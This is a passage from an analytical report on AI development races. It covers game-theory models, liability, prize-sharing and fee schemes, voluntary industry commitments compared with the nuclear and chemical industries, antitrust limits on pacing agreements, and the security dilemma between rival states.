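In the industries above, competition seems to have done the least harm where careless work lost a firm customers or broke an enforced rule. Governments could create similar consequences for careless AI developers, or pay developers to be careful. The right amount is hard to set, because a small penalty may change nothing and a large one could stop work that was worth its risk.

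### A race in which developers copy success

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) used evolutionary game theory in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* to study when an AI race needs regulating. Players in this kind of model imitate others rather than calculate their best choice. They compare their earnings with another player's and tend to copy whoever is doing better, especially if the gap is large. Occasionally, a player tries something else at random.

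In each round, a careful developer pays a small cost and advances one step, while a careless one pays nothing and advances *s* steps, where *s* is more than 1. Both earn a little from products they already sell. The first to complete a set number of steps wins a large prize, which is shared if developers finish together. A developer that skips every precaution has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out only its own earnings.

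Suppose the race has 100 steps, the prize is 10,000 points and *s* is 1.5. Two careful developers finish in 100 rounds and split the prize, so each earns 50 points per round. A careless developer finishes in about 67 rounds, so against a careful rival it wins the whole prize and earns 150 points per round if no disaster happens. The table leaves out the small earnings along the way.

| Points per round | Against a careful rival | Against a careless rival |
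|---|---|---|
| **Careful developer** | 50 | 0 |
| **Careless developer** | 150(1 − *p*) | 75(1 − *p*) |

Two careful developers do better than two careless ones when 50 is more than 75(1 − *p*), which means *p* is above 33 percent. But carelessness keeps spreading until *p* reaches 78 percent. When half of all developers are careful, a careful one averages 25 points and a careless one averages 112.5(1 − *p*), and these are equal when *p* is 78 percent. For any speed *s*, the two limits are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*).

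Regulation helps when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, developers become careful without it. Below 33 percent, the extra speed is worth the risk to developers, so a rule that made everyone careful would leave them worse off. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

The range where regulation helps contains two different games. The payoff table is a prisoner's dilemma up to 67 percent and an assurance game from 67 to 78 percent. Carelessness still spreads in the assurance game because a careful developer wins nothing when it meets a careless one. The range widens with more competitors, and its upper limit rises to 94 percent with five developers, because a larger group is more likely to include a careless one.

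The case against regulating low-risk races depends on counting only the developers' earnings. If every disaster harmed the public as much as it harmed the developers, the lower limit, below which skipping precautions is beneficial, would fall from 33 to 17 percent. If disasters harmed the public far more than the developers, that range would almost disappear.

People may also respond to risk less sharply than the model predicts, as they did in Fernández Domingos and Han's laboratory race, which is based on this family of models.

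### Why reciprocity fails when the prize is near

Han and colleagues add a type of developer that is careful in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. Copying doesn't protect the developer in a 100-step race, because a careless rival gains half a step in the first round. Both then move at the same speed, so the rival finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. In a simulation with *p* at 75 percent, the always-careless type prevailed 81 percent of the time.

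Reciprocity works when the prize is distant. If the race takes a million steps, the prize is worth only about 0.01 points per round, far less than the 4 points per round from the market for existing products. Against a careless rival, a reciprocating developer earns 1.4 points less in the first round than if it were careless too, and loses nothing after that, while an always-careful developer loses 1.4 points in every round. With no outside monitoring, reciprocity outcompetes carelessness once *p* is above 25 percent, while always being careful does so only once *p* is above 64 percent.

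Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) conclude that regulators should treat short and long races differently, and that the races due to end soonest are the most important to regulate. This advice is hard to apply to AI, since researchers disagree about whether there is a prize and how close it is. The result also depends on whoever is slightly ahead winning the whole prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, firms earn profits continuously, so a firm that responds a little late can still do well.

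### Punishing the careless and rewarding the careful

Fining a careless developer does little if the fine is small compared with the prize. In the 100-step race, a developer loses only that round's earnings when inspectors catch it. Even if they caught it every time, it would lose about 160 points on the way to a prize of 10,000.

The follow-up paper *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) therefore studied incentives that change a developer's speed. A careful developer can slow a careless rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. It can also speed up another careful developer by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

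Punishment can work even when it also slows the punisher. By the paper's method, a penalty that halves a careless developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.75, and slows the punisher by the same amount, lowers the upper limit of the problem range from 78 to 67 percent. A penalty that stops the careless developer eliminates the range, even if it stops the punisher too. Real companies might not make that sacrifice, which is a reason to have a regulator impose the penalties.

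However, punishment that slows its target a lot and the punisher little also spreads where the risk is below 33 percent, and there it suppresses speed that benefits developers. Rewards don't have this effect in the model. They help if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. For example, if help adds 1 to a careful developer's speed and takes 0.5 from its helper's, two careful developers that help each other both move at 1.5, as fast as a careless one. The upper limit again falls to 67 percent.

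But a careful developer does even better by accepting help and giving none, so helpers remain rare. Punishment also reduces carelessness more than reward does, unless the reward is both large and efficient. Han and colleagues recommend rewards while a technology's danger is still unknown, and penalties once it is clearly dangerous, as with new aircraft and medical products.

Field evidence suggests that rewards can pay for safety tests, but the right amount is hard to set. Since 1997, American drug companies have been able to earn six extra months without generic competition by testing a medicine in children when the regulator asks. *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (Li et al., 2007) estimated that the returns on nine drugs ranged from a loss of about $9 million to a gain of more than $500 million, so the public paid some companies far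 more than the tests cost. A government could similarly give careful AI developers extra computing power, but this could speed up the race if they used it to build more capable models.

### Penalties only for those who sign

A regulator that doesn't know the risk could let developers choose whether to be liable for penalties. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models an agreement that takes effect only if both rivals sign. If a signatory breaks it, its rival or an outside institution penalises it, but developers that refuse to sign can take risks without penalty. In the model, some careful developers take precautions only when the agreement is in force.

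With the payoffs in the table above, if the risk *p* is 60 percent, two signatories that keep their word get 50 points each. An outsider gets only 30, because its rival skips precautions too, so signing is better. If *p* is 20 percent, two careless developers get 60 each and have no reason to sign. Developers therefore restrain themselves when the risk is above 33 percent, and the regulator doesn't need to know the risk. The penalty is still essential, because without it a developer that signed and then cheated would get 60 points instead of 50 when *p* is 60 percent.

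Han and colleagues report that such commitments lead to socially beneficial outcomes in every short race they consider. But they again judge outcomes by the developers' earnings. A developer whose accidents mostly harm other people might refuse to sign when the public would want it to, and one refusal could lead everyone else to drop their precautions. Askell and colleagues point out that a developer might deliberately create an incentive to bind its own behavior. A company that has called for shared rules could show that it is sincere by accepting a penalty in advance.

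### When a shared disaster stops mattering

A developer might seem to need no penalty if a disaster would ruin it too. David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University, argues otherwise in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan's model begins when either of two rivals could deploy a powerful AI system. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *π* the probability that the system is safe, and *S* the share of the prize that goes to the follower. The leader pays an entry cost, *I*, and a disaster costs each rival *D*. The expected payoffs are

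Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it disappears when a rival compares them. Going first is better when

*V* > *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

Suppose *I* is 10 and *π* is 0.5. If the follower gets a tenth of the prize (*S* = 0.1), a rival prefers to go first once the prize is worth more than 25. If the follower gets four tenths (*S* = 0.4), the prize must be worth more than 100.

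With a prize of 60, a disaster cost of 100 and *S* at 0.1, the leader expects to lose 33 points and the follower 47. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. If the disaster cost rose to 1,000, the leader would expect to lose 483 and the follower 497, so leading would still be 14 points better than following.

This assumes that if one rival waits, the other is certain to deploy an equally dangerous system. If there is some chance that the other also waits, leaving both with zero, the size of the disaster matters a great deal. In the example, waiting is better if that chance is above 30 percent when *D* is 100, and above only 3 percent when *D* is 1,000. Tan acknowledges that in a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, where players choose before the race begins, a large enough disaster can make restraint stable.

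Fear of disaster can also make a developer hurry if it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If it thinks its own system is 50 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 40 percent, and it counts a disaster as a loss of 100 points, that fear adds 10 points to the value of going first. Tan concludes that a limited AI accident would not slow the race unless it led to new rules or payoffs. OpenAI's pauses after the attack on Hugging Face suggest this is too pessimistic about the earlier stages of a race, although they don't show what a developer would do when it was about to win.

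### Making the leader pay for a disaster

Private liability changes the comparison because only the developer that deploys an unsafe system has to pay. If the liability is *P*, a rival prefers to go first when the prize is worth more than

[*I* + (1 − *π*)*P*]/((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

The table shows this threshold for the same example.

| Follower's share of the prize | No liability | Liability of 20 |
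|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 200 |

If *D*, the cost of the disaster to each rival, is 100, deployment benefits the two rivals jointly only when the prize is worth more than 220. In a race where the follower gets nothing, liability alone produces this threshold if it is set at twice *D*, or 200. Like Han and colleagues, Tan leaves the rest of the public out of this calculation.

The main objection is insolvency. A company with assets of 20 can't pay a bill for 200, so it ignores most of the damage it might cause. After an existential disaster, no court would be left to collect anything. Tan proposes making developers set money aside before they deploy, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond. They would forfeit the money if they deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, even if the system caused no harm. Tan accepts that nobody could post twice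 the cost of a global catastrophe, but smaller amounts would still raise the threshold.

That design differs from the formula, which charges the developer only if its system proves unsafe. Forfeiting 20 points for certain would raise the threshold in the example to 75, more than the 50 in the table. But the design penalises missing paperwork rather than danger, so it depends on honest certifiers. New York's emissions garages showed that competition can make inspectors lenient. A developer close to an enormous prize might also choose to forfeit the money.

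Field studies from other industries suggest that liability reduces harm when companies have the funds or insurance to pay for it. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to have financial cover for environmental damage, so they could no longer avoid paying by going bankrupt. Small producers with poor environmental records were especially likely to leave the industry, and environmental damage fell. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, found that leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than 20 percent after a state stopped paying for clean-ups and owners had to rely on private insurance.

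These studies support the idea that firms take more care when they can't avoid paying for the damage they cause. They are weaker evidence about AI disasters, because insurers can use thousands of earlier fuel leaks to price the risk of another, and the damage from a leak is limited. The Texas result also supports one of Sacks's complaints, since financial requirements can drive small firms out of the market.

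### Sharing the prize

Profit-sharing instead reduces the loss from coming second. In the example, increasing the follower's share from 0.1 to 0.4 raises the threshold by 75 points, three times as much as a liability of 20 does. Without any liability, the share would have to be about 0.45 to reach the joint threshold of 220. The required share gets closer to 0.5 as the disaster gets worse, and at exactly 0.5 neither rival has any reason to accept the downside of going first.

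The effect of sharing profits depends on who receives them. Tan cites the windfall clause, a proposed pledge by AI companies to share extremely large profits, as a way to raise *S*. But a pledge to benefit humanity as a whole may give a losing rival very little. In the example, the threshold would rise from 25 to 100 if the leader gave an extra 30 percent of the prize to its rival, but only to 40 if it gave the same amount to the public. Giving the money to the public might be fairer, but it would do less to slow the race.

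A pledge is also easy to make when there is nothing to share, and the eventual winner would have a strong incentive to break it. Developers could make breaking it harder by exchanging shares in advance or having an independent trustee hold them, because a rival would then own part of the prize before anyone won it. This might work between companies in one legal system, but it would be much weaker against a winner powerful enough to ignore the courts, like the one in Tan's model. Rivals that own large parts of each other may also compete less on price and quality, and antitrust authorities could object.

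The evidence that prize-sharing would reduce a safety-harming race comes only from models. Tan recommends combining prize-sharing with inspections. Inspections could make the early part of a race less intense, but they could also cause a trailing developer to rush near the end, when it sees that its rival is about to deploy. A guaranteed share of the prize would give the trailing developer less reason to rush.

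### A fee on acceleration

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a fee that developers would pay voluntarily. A Pigouvian tax charges people for the harm their choices do to others. An independent body would arrange deals in which laboratories share computing power, data or discoveries. Each deal would help both laboratories but also bring deployment closer, leaving less time for safety research. The body would charge the laboratories for that lost time and spend the money on alignment research.

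Suppose a deal brings deployment forward by two months, and each month of safety research makes a safe outcome 0.5 percentage points more likely. The deal adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster, so the fee should be 1 percent of the disaster's cost. Laboratories would pay the fee if it was less than both the value of the deal and the cost of arranging it themselves. Any laboratory that used the body to find a partner and then made later deals privately would lose access to future introductions.

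The fee applies only to acceleration that comes from these deals, so a laboratory that doubled its speed by building its own data centre would pay nothing. The body might therefore add acceleration and charge for it without slowing the original race, so the scheme's benefit depends on what the research achieves.

Kapelko shows that the scheme can fail if the research also makes AI more capable. Once too much of the money goes to such research, more deals can't make up for it. The proposed remedy is to fund only projects whose results correlate little with general capability, but Kapelko concedes that researchers have no agreed way to judge this for interpretability, the study of how models work internally. National AI programmes could also ignore the body, which would need to estimate the cost of a catastrophe. The proposal is supported by a model but no field evidence.

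### Wrong verdicts and developers that leave

Every penalty depends on telling careful developers from careless ones. Suppose a regulator catches 60 percent of careless developers but wrongly penalises 20 percent of careful ones. Taking care then reduces a developer's chance of a penalty by only 40 percentage points, so a fine must be at least two and a half times the profit from carelessness to deter it. A larger fine also does more damage when a careful developer is wrongly penalised, and could drive careful developers away.

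Regulators can reduce these errors by penalising things they can check, such as skipping a required test or hiding its result. But checking that a developer ran a test doesn't help much if the test is uninformative, as some of Astra's were.

Developers might also move abroad to avoid liability. If only one of the rivals in Tan's example faces a liability of 20, the prize above which it prefers to deploy rises from 25 to 50, but its rival's threshold stays at 25. The penalty then may change who deploys first, but it doesn't delay the first deployment. The field evidence on liability offers little guidance here because it covers Texas oil wells, which can't move abroad as AI training can.

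A government can answer part of this objection by applying its rules to all developers that sell in its market, wherever they are based. A company that needs American or European customers would gain little by moving. But such penalties would barely affect a state project built for military or strategic advantage, because it doesn't need foreign customers.

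## Do voluntary commitments and industry agreements hold?

Companies sometimes police each other before a government makes them. If one company's accident could turn the public against the whole industry, even its rivals have a reason to want it to be careful. American nuclear operators and chemical manufacturers each set up a programme to police themselves after a disaster, with very different results.

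### How nuclear operators inspected each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect every plant. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the operators believed another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

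The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant about every two years. Some team members work for other operators, so they know what a well-run control room looks like. INPO grades the plant and shows the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where everyone can see whose plants are doing badly. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer takes them into account.

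At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, this pressure had limited effect until the government's safety regulator acted. INPO criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problems. In 1987 the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), found that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the company's board that senior managers were to blame, and the two top executives soon left.

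Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO's contribution is hard to isolate because the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period and every American operator belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare. Most operators had no competitors in the areas they served, so they could share what they learned without helping a rival.

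### A chemical industry pledge without penalties

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Four years later, the main American chemical trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The association required all its members to take part, but for more than a decade they assessed their own compliance, with no compulsory outside inspection and little risk of a penalty.

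In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, using data on about 3,600 facilities owned by some 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the toxic releases that facilities must report to the government by how poisonous each chemical was, then compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than non-members, and may have improved more slowly.

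Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) reached a harsher conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which covered more than 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001. Plants whose owners took part released 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants whose owners did not. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so membership offset nearly four years of that decline. A simple comparison could mislead if dirtier firms were more likely to join, so the study used instrumental variables, which estimate the effect of membership from differences in who joined that should be unrelated to a plant's own pollution.

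The programme seems to have done better at preventing accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), a companion paper by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, estimated that it reduced them by roughly two thirds. A plausible reason is that an explosion injures a company's own workers and destroys its equipment, whereas routine pollution mostly harms other people. Voluntary codes may help companies avoid harm they would have to pay for themselves, but do little to reduce harm to others.

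### Why a shared reputation wasn't enough

Nuclear operators and chemical companies both had reason to fear a rival's disaster, so this fear can't explain why their programmes differed. A more likely explanation is that nuclear operators faced outside inspectors and were penalised for bad results. A careless chemical company could benefit from its programme's reputation while others did the work.

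The regulators' powers may also have mattered. The NRC could close a plant for the kind of fault INPO found. Chemical companies had regulators too, but much of the pollution in these studies was legal. A regulator adds little pressure if it can't act on the behaviour the industry has promised to change.

This explanation rests on only two industries, which also differed in size and technology. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is stronger than the evidence that INPO made reactors safer, because the chemical studies had non-members for comparison.

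### Did AI companies keep their 2023 promises?

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if it had published enough evidence that it had kept its promise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

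The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which signed a year later than the first companies, scored 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. The forum's members are also some of the largest developers and may have more staff to write reports, so the gap doesn't show that membership made them keep their promises.

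Companies did best on promises that required little of them or helped them sell. All 16 published information about their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues point out is also good marketing. The average score for watermarking and other ways of identifying AI-generated content was 92 percent, but half the companies didn't make the audio or visual models this promise covered, and most of those companies got full marks anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

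A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and describing security measures in detail could help thieves. A high score doesn't prove that the commitments worked, because the company might have done the same without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise promises, suited to what each company does, with public evidence that it has kept them. Six months after signing, a company could report what it has changed.

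No company earned more than a C+ in the December 2025 *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. However, the institute's reviewers graded companies' safety practices in general, not whether they had kept the 2023 promises.

### What the White House Accord adds

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

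The accord, as The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes it, has four layers. Each company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, and so does an independent auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems. The companies also promised to meet to develop standards and best practices.

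The outside auditor is an improvement on the 2023 commitments. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government doesn't appoint a common auditor and there is no single method of testing. The four layers also don't include a penalty, a duty to publish the auditor's findings, or a test result that would oblige a company to stop. A developer could therefore receive a bad audit, report it to its board and release the model anyway without clearly breaking the accord.

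The table compares the accord with earlier programmes.

| Programme | Who checks compliance | Cost of a bad result | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Teams that include other operators' staff | Peer pressure, higher premiums, possible action by the regulator | The industry's chief executives |
| Responsible Care, to 2001 | The company itself | Little | Mainly the company |
| 2023 AI commitments | Nobody | None specified | The public, if the company publishes it |
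| 2026 accord | An internal team and an outside auditor | None specified | The company's board |

AI developers would find some parts of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) hard to copy. Inspectors from a rival laboratory could learn trade secrets, so independent evaluators would have to do the inspections instead. Insurers could reward good audits, but only if they had enough data to judge whether well-audited developers were less likely to cause a disaster. AI companies also compete for the same customers, so a precaution that delays a product costs them more than it would have cost a nuclear operator with a local monopoly.

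The accord may gain some legal weight. On 3 December the Justice Department published a memo on how companies should manage AI and comply with existing law. The memo cites the accord and says companies should have rigorous controls, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). If prosecutors began to treat weak controls as evidence against a company that had caused harm, ignoring the accord would become riskier. But the department says it won't act as a "general regulator" of AI, so developers still have no regulator like the NRC.

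### "We will if they will"

The accord commits each company to look after its own technology, whatever the others do. In a conditional commitment, a company promises to be careful if its rivals are careful too. Hassabis came close to making one when he said he would support a pause if every competitor paused. OpenAI's 2025 clause about competitors instead let the company take less care if a rival did.

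A conditional promise is safer for a developer to make than an unconditional one, because it doesn't require the developer to hold back while its rivals race. But if every developer waits for another to act first, none will hold back, so someone has to collect the promises and announce a starting date once enough developers have signed.

The model of voluntary agreements by Han and colleagues, in which only signatories face penalties, shows how the condition protects careful developers. The model has five types of developer:

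- Two types refuse to sign. One always takes precautions and the other never does.
- Two types sign and keep their word, but skip precautions if their rival won't sign. One punishes cheats and the other leaves that to others.
- The fifth type signs and then cheats.

When the risk of disaster is low, most developers end up refusing to sign an agreement. At intermediate risk, signatories that punish cheats become the most common type of developer. At high risk, developers take precautions without needing an agreement.

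Han and colleagues compare this with punishing every careless developer, whether or not it has signed. Blanket punishment suppresses worthwhile risk-taking when it sets the punished developer back a lot and the punisher only a little. When it sets the punisher back a lot, many developers remain careless. The voluntary agreement does better in both situations, because developers that refuse to sign can take worthwhile risks, while honest signatories don't fall behind a rival that hasn't signed.

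A developer that cheats is harder to deal with, because punishing it can also slow the honest developer. Suppose that in a 100-step race, punishment slows the cheat from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5. If punishing the cheat slows the honest developer only from 1 step per round to 0.7, the honest developer wins in about 142 rounds, while the cheat needs 198. But if it slows the honest developer by a full step per round, the honest developer stops moving and the cheat wins. An outside institution avoids this problem because it can slow the cheat without slowing the honest developer.

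The case for conditional pledges over blanket regulation rests on this model, which leaves out harm to the public and assumes that someone can tell when a signatory has cheated. Wang and colleagues could find public evidence for only about half of what companies had promised in 2023. A penalty is hard to justify when nobody can tell whether a company broke a promise or kept it without publishing the evidence.

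Larger groups also need a rule about how many developers must sign. If each of five developers is 90 percent likely to be willing to sign, requiring four signatures instead of five raises the chance of an agreement from 59 to 92 percent. But one developer may then stay outside the agreement and race, so the agreement will last only if the others can tolerate that.

### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

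An agreement strong enough to slow the race might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms (the rule of reason). But some agreements, such as price-fixing and bare promises to limit output, are illegal per se, so a good purpose is no defence. A court might treat an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output.

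A safety motive may not help much even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court held that the association couldn't justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. The case for pacing AI depends on a similar claim, that competition makes developers careless.

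Developers can share safety findings without agreeing on a pace of development. If one developer tells others how attackers broke into its model, they can all fix the same weakness and still compete to release the best product. But if they agree on a release date, customers lose the chance to get a better model sooner. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, sharing information about vulnerabilities and incidents carries less antitrust risk. The analysis places release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation closer to the conduct that antitrust law forbids.

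| What developers do | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Decide separately to slow down | Very low |
| Share vulnerabilities, incidents and defences | Low if the exchange is narrow |
| Agree on common safety standards | Depends on the effect on products and smaller rivals |
| Exchange details of unreleased models | Higher |
| Agree on a pace or release date | Highest |

These ratings are approximate, since no court has yet ruled on an AI pacing agreement.

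### What American officials said

In his September essay, Amodei requested a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that developers did not need to wait for an exemption to begin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). By then, OpenAI had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

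Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that leading companies would use both to keep out competitors. Stanley Woodward, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. On 17 September he said the government was considering updating its guidance on sharing cybersecurity information, and that any leading developer with a concern could have a meeting. According to Perfil, none had asked for one. By early October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

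In the 2014 guidance Woodward had in mind, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq describes this as a useful model for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities, but not necessarily for agreements about the pace of development. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, also thinks legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

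### A lawsuit over public statements

On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely on the day Amodei published his essay and the other companies' leaders publicly supported it. They want to represent subscribers nationwide, who they say would get less for their money. They don't object to a company deciding by itself to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

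The plaintiffs will have to prove that these public statements amounted to an agreement. They may also struggle to show that the agreement harmed them. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent case in which consumers claimed that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available. AI subscribers would find it similarly hard to show which models they had missed.

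Even a weak lawsuit can make executives cautious, and conditional commitments are especially awkward because they invite rivals to respond. The FTC can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2010 it settled such a case with the truck-rental company U-Haul, partly over remarks its chief executive made about prices on an investor call. Lawyers might also advise an AI executive against publicly offering to pause if others do, even though the offer concerns safety rather than prices.

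### The arguments over an exemption

Companies could get legal protection in several forms. Congress could exempt specified agreements from antitrust law. A safe harbour would protect companies that met certain conditions. In guidance, antitrust agencies only explain when they expect to take action, so guidance can't stop a private lawsuit, although judges may find it persuasive. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to state in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan.

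The case for an antitrust exemption or safe harbour is that weaker assurances may not be enough. Private plaintiffs can win three times their losses in an antitrust case, so a company might avoid even lawful cooperation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already reduces the possible damages for joint research ventures that notify the government, but Holland & Knight consider its protection only partial.

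Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another feared that Congress would write rules that technology would soon make obsolete. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the experts, so their answers are more useful as a guide to the arguments than as a measure of expert opinion.

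Under Responsible Care, chemical companies were free to adopt common codes, but many still didn't reduce their pollution faster than companies outside the program. Similarly, an antitrust exemption would make it legal for AI developers to promise to slow down together, but it wouldn't make them keep the promise. Congress could protect only agreements that have a public authority's approval, a fixed end date, independent inspections, and penalties. Smaller developers would need a way to object to terms that shut them out.

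As of mid-November, the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety cooperation. The Justice Department and FTC had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and they collected comments on a replacement in early 2026. The December memo on corporate AI use does not address whether rivals may agree to slow down.

Developers could avoid much of the legal risk if Congress set the limits itself, because they would be obeying a law instead of making a deal. One of the Chamber's experts preferred this solution, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentives to keep AI safe. Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that a truce may depend on rivals learning quickly when one of them speeds up, but exchanging details of unreleased AI systems is one of the legally riskier forms of cooperation. Until Congress sets limits,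 an independent evaluator could reduce that risk by inspecting each developer's confidential records and telling the others only whether that developer had kept its published commitments.

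## Can rival states agree to restrain AI development?

Congress could make American developers slow down together, but no authority could make the United States and China do the same. An agreement between the two would last only while each government thought it was better off keeping it. If one side broke the agreement, the other could lose market share and might also be left at a military disadvantage.

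Rival states have agreed to limit warships and nuclear missiles, and nearly every country has renounced biological weapons. Some governments kept these promises, but others ran large secret weapons programmes.

### Does AI favour the attacker?

In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the severity of a security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A fortress gives neighbours little reason for fear because it can't be used to invade them. The purpose of a tank is harder to judge because it can be used to defend a border or to cross it.

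| | States can tell defence from attack | States can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence has the advantage** | Very stable | Rivals are suspicious, but each can protect itself without threatening the other much |
| **Attack has the advantage** | Peaceful states can show their intentions by buying defensive weapons | Most dangerous |

Nobody knows yet whether advanced AI will favour attack over defence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews fears that it could help attackers invent biological weapons, or find the submarines and mobile missile launchers that a country needs to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because he thinks countries could take countermeasures that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome. In computer security, the ability to find flaws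 helps both attackers and defenders, so the advantage may depend on who finds a flaw first and how quickly the defender fixes it.

Mistaken fears can be dangerous too. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state that wrongly expects a rival to strike first might still be quick to use force in a crisis.

The answer to Jervis's other question is clearer. Outsiders usually can't tell defensive work on general-purpose AI from offensive work. The same chips can train a model to design medicines or to choose targets. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that existing tests measure its abilities poorly. Some systems that look defensive would also help an attacker. A perfect missile shield, for example, would let its owner attack without fearing retaliation.

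That puts general-purpose AI in the right-hand column of the table, where rivals have reason to suspect each other. We can still only guess whether it belongs in the top or bottom row.

### Enough inspection, but not too much

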